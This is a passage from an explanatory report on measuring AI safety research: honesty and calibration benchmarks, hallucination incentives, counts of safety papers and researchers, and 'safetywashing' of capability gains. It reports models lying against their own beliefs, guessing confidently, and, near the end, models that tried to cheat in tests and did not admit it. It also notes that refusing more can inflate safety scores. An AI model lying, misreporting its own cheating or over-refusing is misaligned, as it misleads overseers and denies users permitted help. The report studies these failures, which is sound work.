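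But some of the negative relation may come from the scoring. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently has no belief by this definition, so it can't lie. Ren and colleagues found that answers become more consistent as models grow. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 examples and a large one on 90, and each contradicts its belief 40% of the time. The small model tells 20 lies and the large one 36, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, although they are equally likely to lie about something they believe. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an extreme case, a base model that scored well on MASK because it seldom answered coherently.

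The 2025 correlation is therefore decent evidence that scale doesn't make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest. Results from 2026 fit the first conclusion. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a normalised version of the honesty score and found that most of the models it tested scored around 45%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. Such a large gap suggests a developer's choices greatly affect how honest a model is.

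Targeted methods can also raise honesty in a single model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of shifting a model's internal activity towards honest answers as it writes. The share of honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Steering doesn't teach a model new facts, so the increase probably didn't come from greater knowledge. The gains were smaller on prompts that invite made-up statistics.

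It is less clear where lying begins. Some MASK prompts ask the model to continue a user's draft that already contains a falsehood, such as the claim that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated lie detector on these prompts. In 11 of its 13 false alarms, the detector treated continuing the draft as asserting the claim, while the benchmark's judge did not. People could reasonably disagree about these cases too.

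MASK scores may also be a poor guide to deception in other settings. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a game in which an impostor has to fool the other players, and their MASK scores didn't significantly predict how often they won as the impostor. But 12 models is a small sample, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

### Why two calibration scores disagree

The simple form of the Brier score given earlier, for a model that always states the same confidence, extends to a model that states many. Take all the answers with stated confidence *c*, and let *p* be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over all the answers gives

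Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part, the calibration term, is zero when every stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The second, the refinement term, shrinks when the model can sort its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For a model that is usually right, it also shrinks as accuracy rises. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first term and leaves out the second.

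The two hypothetical models below each give half their answers at one confidence level and half at another. Lower values are better in the last four rows.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First half of answers | 60% sure, right 60% of the time | 95% sure, right 80% of the time |
| Second half of answers | 80% sure, right 80% of the time | 100% sure, right 95% of the time |
| Accuracy | 70% | 87.5% |
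| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Refinement term | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.116 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 11.2 points |

Model X is perfectly calibrated and Model Y is overconfident throughout, yet Y has a much better Brier score. This is typical, because the refinement term usually varies more between models than the calibration term does. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90% at a single confidence level, the refinement term falls by 0.15, while being overconfident by 15 points adds only 0.0225 to the score.

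This explains the Brier score's 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models. For RMS calibration error, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20.1%. The figures for vision models were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2% respectively. With 26 chat models, the true correlation for RMS calibration error could be anywhere from about −20% to 55%, but the Brier score's correlation is clearly high.

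A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an RMS calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. A paper on calibration should also show that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Companies can't be relied on to produce good calibration as a side effect of making products. In the same comparison, RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training that turns a model into an assistant seems to have made calibration worse.

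### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. The first is a model's initial training, which would lead to hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors.

They start by turning the model into a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid. If the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, the classifier calls it valid. They then imagine testing it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the classifier is wrong at a rate *m*, the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

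2*m* − (valid answers / possible errors) − *δ*

where *δ* is a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the training data, and is usually small after initial training. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and *δ* is zero, the model gives a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time.

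Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. For facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after initial training should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved an earlier form of this result. (In both papers, "calibrated" describes a model's probabilities over text, and not the confidence it states to a user.)

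These limits don't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". The second cause is that most benchmarks don't reward this answer. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

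They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.6 and should answer.

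*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row shows what they would score if one point were deducted for each mistake.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

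On accuracy alone, the model that was wrong three times out of four comes out ahead.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the research, tested a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a company that chose its methods by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. Still, OpenAI released a model that abstains on half of these questions, which suggests that leaderboard scores don't fully determine what companies release.

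### Which of this work to count

The case for treating hallucination as a product problem is that customers notice it. A lawyer who gets invented citations from a chatbot will complain or switch to another, and developers can reduce such errors with larger models and web search, which they want anyway. The case for treating it as a safety problem is that people may act on false medical advice, and nobody can properly supervise a system that presents guesses as facts.

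Each argument fits a different way of reducing hallucination. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. One team gives it a search engine, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another team teaches the original chatbot to recognise some of the questions it can't answer, so it still gets 60 right but declines 20 and gets 20 wrong. Both teams have halved the number of hallucinations, but the first has made the chatbot more capable, while the second has made its limits easier to see. If a paper reports only the hallucination rate, readers can't tell which kind of improvement it describes.

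A model's ability to decline questions it can't answer doesn't depend simply on its size. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about microbes that don't exist and let them answer "NA". Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The small model gpt-5-nano did best, just ahead of the full GPT-5, but the worst model was also small.

| Property | Default for a general overview | What a paper should report |
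|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | List separately, outside the totals. | Shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| Honesty | Count it. | Lies and evasions by the same model before and after, and how often it has a consistent belief |
| Calibration, including knowing when to abstain | Count it, marked as partly commercial. | RMS calibration error, accuracy, and whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |

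The totals exclude accuracy research, even though a wrong drug dose can kill. Almost any fact could matter to someone's safety, so counting accuracy for that reason would include most research on making models more knowledgeable. It would also credit work that developers already have strong incentives to do. The hypothetical hallucination fix from earlier, which checks a chatbot's statements against documents, belongs under accuracy unless there is evidence that the chatbot also got better at admitting ignorance.

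Of the three, honesty research has the strongest claim to count as AI safety research and the weakest commercial support. A supervisor who relies on a model's account of its own work needs to know whether the model will contradict what it represents as true when it has a reason to. But when a company asks a chatbot for a misleading press statement, a model that complies satisfies the customer and misleads the public, and a developer that trains its model to refuse may lose the sale. There is a real objection that the model that complies is only being obedient and that the person who asked for the statement is the one lying, but the supervisor would still need to know whether the model's reports are honest.

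MASK measures only false statements, so a model that evaded every awkward question would get a perfect honesty score. A paper on honesty should therefore report evasions too.

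## Counting papers and researchers under narrow and broad rules

The apparent size of the field depends on rules such as excluding accuracy research but including honesty research. Published counts of safety papers range from 80, at three companies over two and a half years, to about 56,000 worldwide over six years. The people who produced these counts disagree about what safety research is, but they also searched in different places, and where they searched often affects the count more.

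### A counting procedure

1. Fix the inclusion rule. Write it down before looking at any totals, with a decision on each disputed area.
2. Choose where the papers or people will come from, such as a set of conferences, a list of organisations or a database of the whole literature.
3. Classify every item by the rule.
4. Audit a sample by hand, including items that the classifier rejected.
5. Publish nested counts: the core that almost everyone would accept, the core plus the disputed areas, and everything that a broad rule would include.

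The sources used for a count also limit what it includes, and they can exclude more than the written rule does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers on AI safety and ethics, and drew the safety papers from a list of 35 labs. This is a good way to find people who call their work safety, but it misses a statistician who has never dealt with those labs. Another database, of nearly 4,000 safety papers, grew from about 350 starting papers. Its compiler collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, had a language model pick out the relevant ones, and warns that the result is biased towards the starting set.

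An audit has to cover rejected papers because there are so many of them. If a classifier flags *F* papers and rejects *U*, then

true total ≈ *F* × *p* + *U* × *m*

where *p* is the share of flagged papers that belong and *m* is the share of rejected papers that should have been flagged. Suppose a classifier flags 2,328 papers and rejects 53,466. An auditor reads 200 of the flagged papers and agrees with 170, then reads 400 of the rejected ones and finds 2 mistakes. The estimate is

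2,328 × 0.85 + 53,466 × 0.005 ≈ 1,979 + 267 = 2,246

That is close to 2,328, but the 267 is based on two papers and has a 95% interval of about 30 to 960. The auditor would do better to take most of the second sample from neighbouring subjects, such as fairness and the robustness of narrow models, where the missed papers are likely to be.

Nested counts are worth the extra work because readers need different totals. A funder may need only the core count, while a government that wants to know how many people could advise it on AI failures may need the broadest one. If a report gives only one of these totals, readers can't work out the other from it.

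### Safety papers at three conferences

A public tracker from 2026 comes closest to supplying nested counts. Its compilers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and put each into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
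- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

| Conference year | Classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

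The share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure depends on a starting point of nine papers. If the classifier had found three more in 2019, the rise would have been 19-fold. The 5.5-fold increase since 2023 is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers.

The language model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Alignment training and adversarial robustness are the most disputed of these, and a nested count can add them one at a time:

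| Count | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment training or adversarial robustness | 1,573 | 2.8% |
| With alignment training | 2,030 | 3.6% |
| With both | 2,328 | 4.2% |

So the two disputed subdomains make up about a third of the field at these conferences. The count of 1,573 leaves out both, and is better read as a minimum for the defaults suggested above, which would keep most work on refusal training and defences against attacks. Someone who also excludes interpretability, because tools for understanding a model can help to improve it, would count 916 papers, or 1.6%.

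Even under the narrower rule, the share of papers that count as safety research rose at least sixfold between 2019 and 2026. The compilers' summary doesn't give yearly totals for each subdomain, but the overall figures are enough to establish this minimum. The narrower rule removes 755 papers. If all of them came from 2026, which is very unlikely, 244 of that year's 11,979 papers would still count, or 2.0%. The 2019 share was at most 0.3%, the figure before any papers are removed.

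The true rise was probably steeper. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, so removing it reduces the counts for those years by a larger proportion than the counts for later years.

Adding the class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability would instead make relative growth look smaller. The summary gives no total for this class, but anyone can count it from the compilers' published data files. Every 558 papers in it would raise the overall share by one percentage point. Suppose, for illustration, that it made up a steady 5% of accepted papers. The combined share would then rise from 5.3% in 2019 to 13.3% in 2026, which is the same gain of 8 points but a 2.5-fold increase instead of a 25-fold one. Anyone who describes safety research as booming should therefore say which counting rule they are using.

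It would be better to split that class. It probably mixes honesty research, which belongs in the core, with work on factual accuracy and on explaining small classifiers. The compilers also had the language model score each safety paper on a 7-point rubric for how central safety is to it. Defining the core by a minimum score instead of by subdomain would keep a paper on rewards that resist flattery and drop one that mentions alignment only in its introduction.

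*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a check on these results. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and describes the choice of definitions for the models as the main design decision. Silva's definitions are close to the tracker's, with work on highly capable systems classed as safety and work on robustness and explanation for narrow models classed separately.

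| 2020–2025 | Silva, ten conferences | Tracker, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 1,320 |
| Share overall | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Share in 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Share in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |

The ten conferences include the tracker's three, so the two sets share many papers. The agreement suggests that language models apply this kind of rule fairly consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rule is the right one.

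Both counts also miss work that never reaches a main conference programme, and a good deal of safety research appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts. The tracker found only nine papers on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, and five on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The tracker's compilers say their figures measure how far safety has entered mainstream AI research more than the state of the field.

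### ETO's 56,000 articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory casts a much wider net. It lists 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, and gives their share of the world total as 21%. Dividing one by the other gives the total:

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,300

China's 6,772 articles are 12% of the total, which implies almost the same total as the American figures. Because ETO rounds its percentages, the American figures fit any total from about 55,000 to 57,700.

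Over the same six years, the conference tracker has 585 safety papers. ETO's count under its broad definition is nearly a hundred times larger, but differences in definition don't explain most of the gap. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million English-language AI articles.

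| 2019–2024 | ETO | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | About 2,000,000 | 31,566 |
| Safety papers | About 56,000 | 585 |
| Share | 2.8% | 1.9% |

ETO has about 96 times as many safety papers, mostly because it has about 63 times as many papers overall. Its share of safety papers is only 1.5 times as high.

Even the factor of 1.5 doesn't measure the effect of the broader rule, because ETO's collection includes journals, preprints and small conferences, which may publish more or less safety research than the three big conferences under any definition. ETO's share and the tracker's share without the disputed subdomains are both 2.8%, but the match is a coincidence, since the first figure comes from applying a broad rule to one body of papers and the second from applying a narrow rule to another. Measuring the effect of the definition itself would require applying both rules to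 the same few hundred papers.

ETO is unusually open about its errors. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and other researchers independently labelled 256 of them. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. When ETO tested its classifier against labelled articles, 73.1% of those it flagged really were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). If these rates held for the whole literature, the corrected total would be

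56,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 51,000

About 15,000 articles would be in the count by mistake and about 10,000 missing from it, so the errors would largely cancel out.

However, the precision figure may not hold for AI research as a whole. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, roughly ten times the share it finds there. The rarer safety articles are, the more irrelevant articles a classifier can wrongly flag for each safety article it finds. But ETO chose many of its labelled articles from safety-related sources, which probably made the irrelevant ones harder to reject than a typical paper on, say, image compression. A new audit of a few hundred flagged articles would show which effect is larger.

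Comparisons between ETO's own editions are also risky. *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30% had American authors. The American share is now 21%. Between the two editions, ETO rebuilt its data on where authors work. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of publications as a result. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warns that some counts fell because of corrected affiliations. The period covered also moved forward by a year, and Chinese and Indian output has been growing faster than American output. The two headline figures don't show how much each change contributed, so trends should be measured within a single edition.

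### What counts of company papers include

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted them into nine approaches to safety, including "enhancing human feedback", so the count includes at least some preference research.

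The total is low partly because of how the team searched. They looked for keywords in paper titles and took papers linked from the companies' websites. One reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work said that the data missed about half of it, and the team accepted this as a limitation. They also let each company decide what a paper is, so they included Anthropic's short research updates, which Anthropic's website calls papers. The team found no papers from these companies on two other approaches, but because the search was so incomplete, this is weak evidence that the companies neglect them.

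Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used some of the same data in a broader count.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same, plus Meta and Microsoft |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Scope | Technical research on models before release | Technical and policy research, before and after release |
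| Safety papers | 80 | 383 |
| Papers per company per month | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The broader count has nearly five times as many papers, but only about 1.4 times as many per company per month. This suggests that the extra companies and years explain more of the gap than the broader definition does, though the comparison is crude because the companies differ in size and publish more in some years than others.

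The definition matters more for the conclusions of Strauss and colleagues, who find that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing while problems in actual use get little attention. Their alignment category includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, so a company that publishes more papers on making its chatbot pleasant appears to be doing more alignment research. Strauss and colleagues could still be right that companies study bias, persuasion and medical use too little, but the rising alignment figure doesn't show that companies are working harder on safety.

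The share of company research that is about safety is also uncertain. Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers and 2,157 generative AI papers from the five companies, which gives a share of 18% if the second count includes the first. But their total of 9,439 papers, which also covers six universities, adds up only if the generative AI counts exclude safety papers. In that case, the company share is 383 out of 2,540, or 15%.

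Counts also differ in how they treat joint papers. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit in most of their analysis, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. This shrinks their sample by around two-fifths. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers and led 42 of them. Either number is defensible, but a comparison between companies should use the same counting method for all of them.

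A broad rule can also change which companies seem to lead. ETO credits IBM with 241 safety articles and Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts, with 93. Bosch's count alone is higher than the total Delaney and colleagues found for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, though it covers a longer period. ETO can reasonably count research on whether a car recognises a pedestrian, but most people don't have that in mind when they ask which companies lead in AI safety. Part of the difference may also come from the data, because OpenAlex, one of the research databases ETO uses, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it.

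### Counting researchers

Headcounts are rougher than paper counts because there is no register of who works on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Two people who each spend half their working time on safety count as one FTE. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each.

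The first version of the list included Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A commenter noticed, and McAleese removed the duplicate. The corrected list has one entry for Apart, with 30 FTEs. Its rows add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations that have closed. The published total had been 620, so the mistake made little difference to the total.

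Among large companies, McAleese gives Anthropic 40 full-time equivalents, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, or 90 in total. Commenters found some of these figures surprisingly low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that the list includes only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

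The Shallow Review, the annual map of technical safety work, estimates that more than 100 FTEs work on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors, which most of the big companies fund. These people may not all work at the four companies, but the estimate suggests that 90 is too low for all the safety work done there. Most rules count defences against misuse as core safety work, so differences in definition don't fully explain the shortfall.

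The Shallow Review puts the number of full-time equivalents working on iterative alignment, which includes RLHF, at ">500 in some sense". Adding 500 to McAleese's 604 gives 1,104, an increase of 83%. Some people might be in both figures, but the 500 are mainly in companies' post-training teams, and McAleese counts only 90 people at the four large companies. Even if all 90 were also among the 500, the total would be 1,014.

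The words "in some sense" are a bigger problem. A post-training team works on helpfulness, coding, tone and refusals, and only some of that should count. The total depends on the share *f* of the team's time that goes to safety:

total FTEs = 604 + 500 × *f*

| Share of post-training time counted as safety | Technical safety FTEs |
|---|---|
| None | 604 |
| 10% | 654 |
| 25% | 729 |
| All | 1,104 |

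These totals assume exactly 500 people and no overlap. A share of 10% to 25% seems plausible if refusal and honesty training count and general helpfulness training doesn't, but this is a guess. The companies may not know the share either, since one training run often serves both purposes. An overview should therefore list the 604 and the 500 separately.

McAleese's model has technical FTEs growing by 21% a year, but it gives every organisation its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early headcounts and understates growth. McAleese's separate estimate from 2022 was 300 technical FTEs, and a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. However, the 2025 list also covers more organisations, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

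### What narrow counts miss

Estimates of the field are usually criticised for including product work, but it is equally fair to criticise them for leaving out safety researchers. An academic who works on technical safety told McAleese that the list measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. Many researchers do similar work in university departments without using the label, and the commenter also recommended looking at Chinese institutes. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the commenter expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese largely agreed, and gave the example of someone who is left out of the 604 because they call themselves a language-model researcher, though they divide their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

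Another commenter estimated the size of the gap. McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising as organisations that were previously missed are added. If the same happens to the 2025 figure, the true number is 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. This probably overstates the gap, because some of the upward revision came from the new assumption about organisations' early size, but it is still plausible that the 2025 figure is too low.

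The conference tracker offers better evidence. Its compilers searched the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including thanks in the acknowledgments. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had one. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The search misses some ties (the compilers estimate about 10% of affiliations), but far too few to alter the conclusion that most safety papers at these conferences now come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

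The number of researchers behind these papers is unknown. In 2026, 804 papers had no detected tie. If each took half a year of one person's full-time work, that would be about 400 FTEs from two conferences alone. Some of these authors may have been doing the same research five years ago under a different name, and others may have added the word "alignment" because it became fashionable. The compiler of the 4,000-paper database thinks most such papers are not substantive and exist mainly to advance academic careers. That may be true, but it is a complaint about quality, and anyone who leaves out weak papers by academics should apply the same standard to papers from safety organisations.

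Silva's objection to narrow counts is more basic. Defining safety around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, Silva argues, means deciding whose harm is a catastrophe and whose is merely bias. Among 254 papers focused on race, Silva found only three that describe racial harm in safety terms. Silva also reports that no safety paper makes race central, but this is largely because the language models had to give each paper exactly one class, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics.

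The finding about the three papers is harder to explain away because it concerns the words authors use. It doesn't settle whether bias research belongs under AI safety, and ETO and the conference tracker differ on this. The tracker at least has a separate class for ethics and fairness, which a compiler could publish as an outer layer of the nested count. Readers who side with Silva could then add it without changing the core for everyone else.

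## Checking claims of safety progress

Even a paper included in the narrowest count of safety research can report a gain that came from using a larger model. Scholl (2022) gave "safetywashing" its current meaning in the July forum post *Safetywashing*, which proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintains cheaply and has spent many millions of dollars advertising. The AI example was a company that trained models to use every kind of software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter remembered hearing the word in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, so Scholl probably spread it more than invented it.

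Scholl didn't assume that everyone who misleadingly describes their work as alignment is lying. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels save money and probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment. But as more money and attention go to AI alignment, more people have a reason to describe their work as alignment.

The analogy is imperfect because anyone with the right instruments can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe. People can therefore use the accusation to attack any approach to safety they dislike. Ren and colleagues' test partly fixes this by giving both sides a number to argue about.

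### Three causes with little evidence

Ren and colleagues name three causes of safetywashing:

- Association. People accept research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even when the same work under other names would pass for ordinary capability research.
- Public relations. Companies report safety scores that rise with capability because they want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching.
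- Grant applications. Researchers describe capability work as safety work because some funders pay for safety.

All three are plausible, but Ren and colleagues offer no data on how common any of them is. Their correlations show that developers have the opportunity, but not whether or why anyone took it.

There is some historical evidence that work gets classified as safety research by association, since RLHF got its safety label partly because of who developed it and the name of OpenAI's alignment team. But those researchers also had safety reasons for the work, so this example can't separate the effect of their reputation from that of the work itself. A better test would be to give reviewers the same papers with and without the authors' names and compare how they classify them.

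There are clear examples of companies presenting capability-linked results as safety progress, but much less evidence that they do so for public relations. A company may report a familiar benchmark because it is cheap to run or because the last release used it. The evidence of a public relations motive would be stronger if a company kept the safety benchmarks on which it had improved and dropped those on which it had got worse.

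The evidence on grant applications is the weakest. To show that they are a cause, someone would have to compare what researchers told funders about a project with what they told colleagues.

People can also mislead themselves. A commenter on Scholl's post, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy, admitted looking for something that "looks like contributing to AI safety", with little idea of how it would help. This is one person's account, but it is first-hand and suggests that some safetywashing comes from wishful thinking.

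### The BBQ bias benchmark

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, in nine categories such as race, age and religion. One of its two kinds of question, the ambiguous kind, leaves out a fact needed to answer it. Desai and colleagues give an example in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype.

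Disambiguated questions supply the missing fact. If the text added that Maria lifts twice as much as John, the right answer would be Maria. These questions are included for comparison, because a model that answered "can't tell" to everything would get every ambiguous question right but the disambiguated ones wrong.

Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of −37.3% with scores on ambiguous questions and 76.8% with scores on disambiguated ones. With 26 independent models, Fisher's approximation gives ranges of about −66% to 2% and 54% to 89%, so the difference is far too large to be chance. The gap is easy to explain because a disambiguated question mostly tests reading.

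A single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark can hide what happened on the half that tests for bias, as in this invented case:

| Share of right answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 90% | 86% |
| Disambiguated questions | 78% | 94% |
| Overall | 84% | 90% |

The new model reads better and stereotypes more, or at least guesses more, and its overall score is 6 points higher.

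Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes tend to follow stereotypes, even on the ambiguous half. Two models could each get 80 of 100 ambiguous questions right, with the first following the stereotype in 19 of its 20 mistakes and the second in 10 of 20. Only the first leans towards stereotypes, but their accuracy is identical. BBQ has a separate bias score that measures this difference, but companies more often report accuracy.

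Desai and colleagues tested what BBQ accuracy measures by comparing its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. The average was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), and the result held for both older and newer models. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, though, so it isn't very hard for reasoning benchmarks to correlate better with BBQ. Their explanation is that a model may answer "John" because it reasons badly rather than because it is biased. That could be true of some models, but in 2024 more capable models did no better on ambiguous questions. The link with reasoning more likely comes from the disambiguated half of the benchmark.

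None of this has stopped companies from using BBQ accuracy as a safety result. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind in 2024 for presenting higher scores on the disambiguated questions in this way. Companies usually publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists which of its 56 benchmarks companies used in 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of the releases used BBQ accuracy:

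| Release | Bias tests reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | BBQ accuracy only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | BBQ accuracy and one other |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | BBQ accuracy only |

The list has no bias benchmark for the other eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers may have used tests outside the 56. Readers learn very little about bias from a company that reports only BBQ accuracy, though the company may not be trying to mislead anyone.

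The entry for xAI's Grok 4.1, by contrast, lists a sycophancy test and WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge. In 2024, more capable models scored as less safe on both, so a company would find it hard to improve on either through capability alone. Reporting these tests does not mean that Grok 4.1 did well on them.

### How to read a claim

One proposed remedy is to make researchers explain themselves. Dan Hendrycks, in a comment under Scholl's post, recommended a questionnaire for any paper that claims to reduce existential risk from AI. Authors would have to say how the work helps and show that it doesn't just advance capabilities. Another commenter compared this to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in as a formality, and thought it might increase safetywashing by making researchers talk about safety when they had nothing to say. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a specific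 written claim at least gives critics something to challenge. Both seem right. The form is useful only if somebody checks the answers, and a reader can do much of that checking without a form:

1. Find the metric. Look for the exact benchmark, the part of it that the company used, the scoring rule and which direction is safer. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On that rule a model that declines to answer looks the same as one that lacks the dangerous knowledge.
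2. Compare models of equal capability. A company that announces its safest model yet is usually comparing it with its own earlier, weaker models. If a rival model with similar capability has a similar safety score, capability may be enough to explain the improvement.
3. Look for a same-model comparison. The best evidence is a test of one model with and without the safety method, with capability scores for both versions.
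4. Check for over-refusal, since a model can score as safer by refusing more of everything. For an agent, the equivalent check is how many ordinary tasks it still completes.
5. Ask what greater capability alone would have produced. Multiply the rise in capability by the slope across other models, and subtract the result from the rise in safety.

A claim of safety progress is also weak if it relies on a model's own account of whether it failed. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during a test, those that had tried to cheat did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

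Many announcements will fail on the third point, because a company that sells only the finished model has little reason to publish results for an unfinished one. The claim can still be true, but it is then evidence only that this product behaves better, not that any particular piece of safety research made it better.

### Two leading models and how often they cheat

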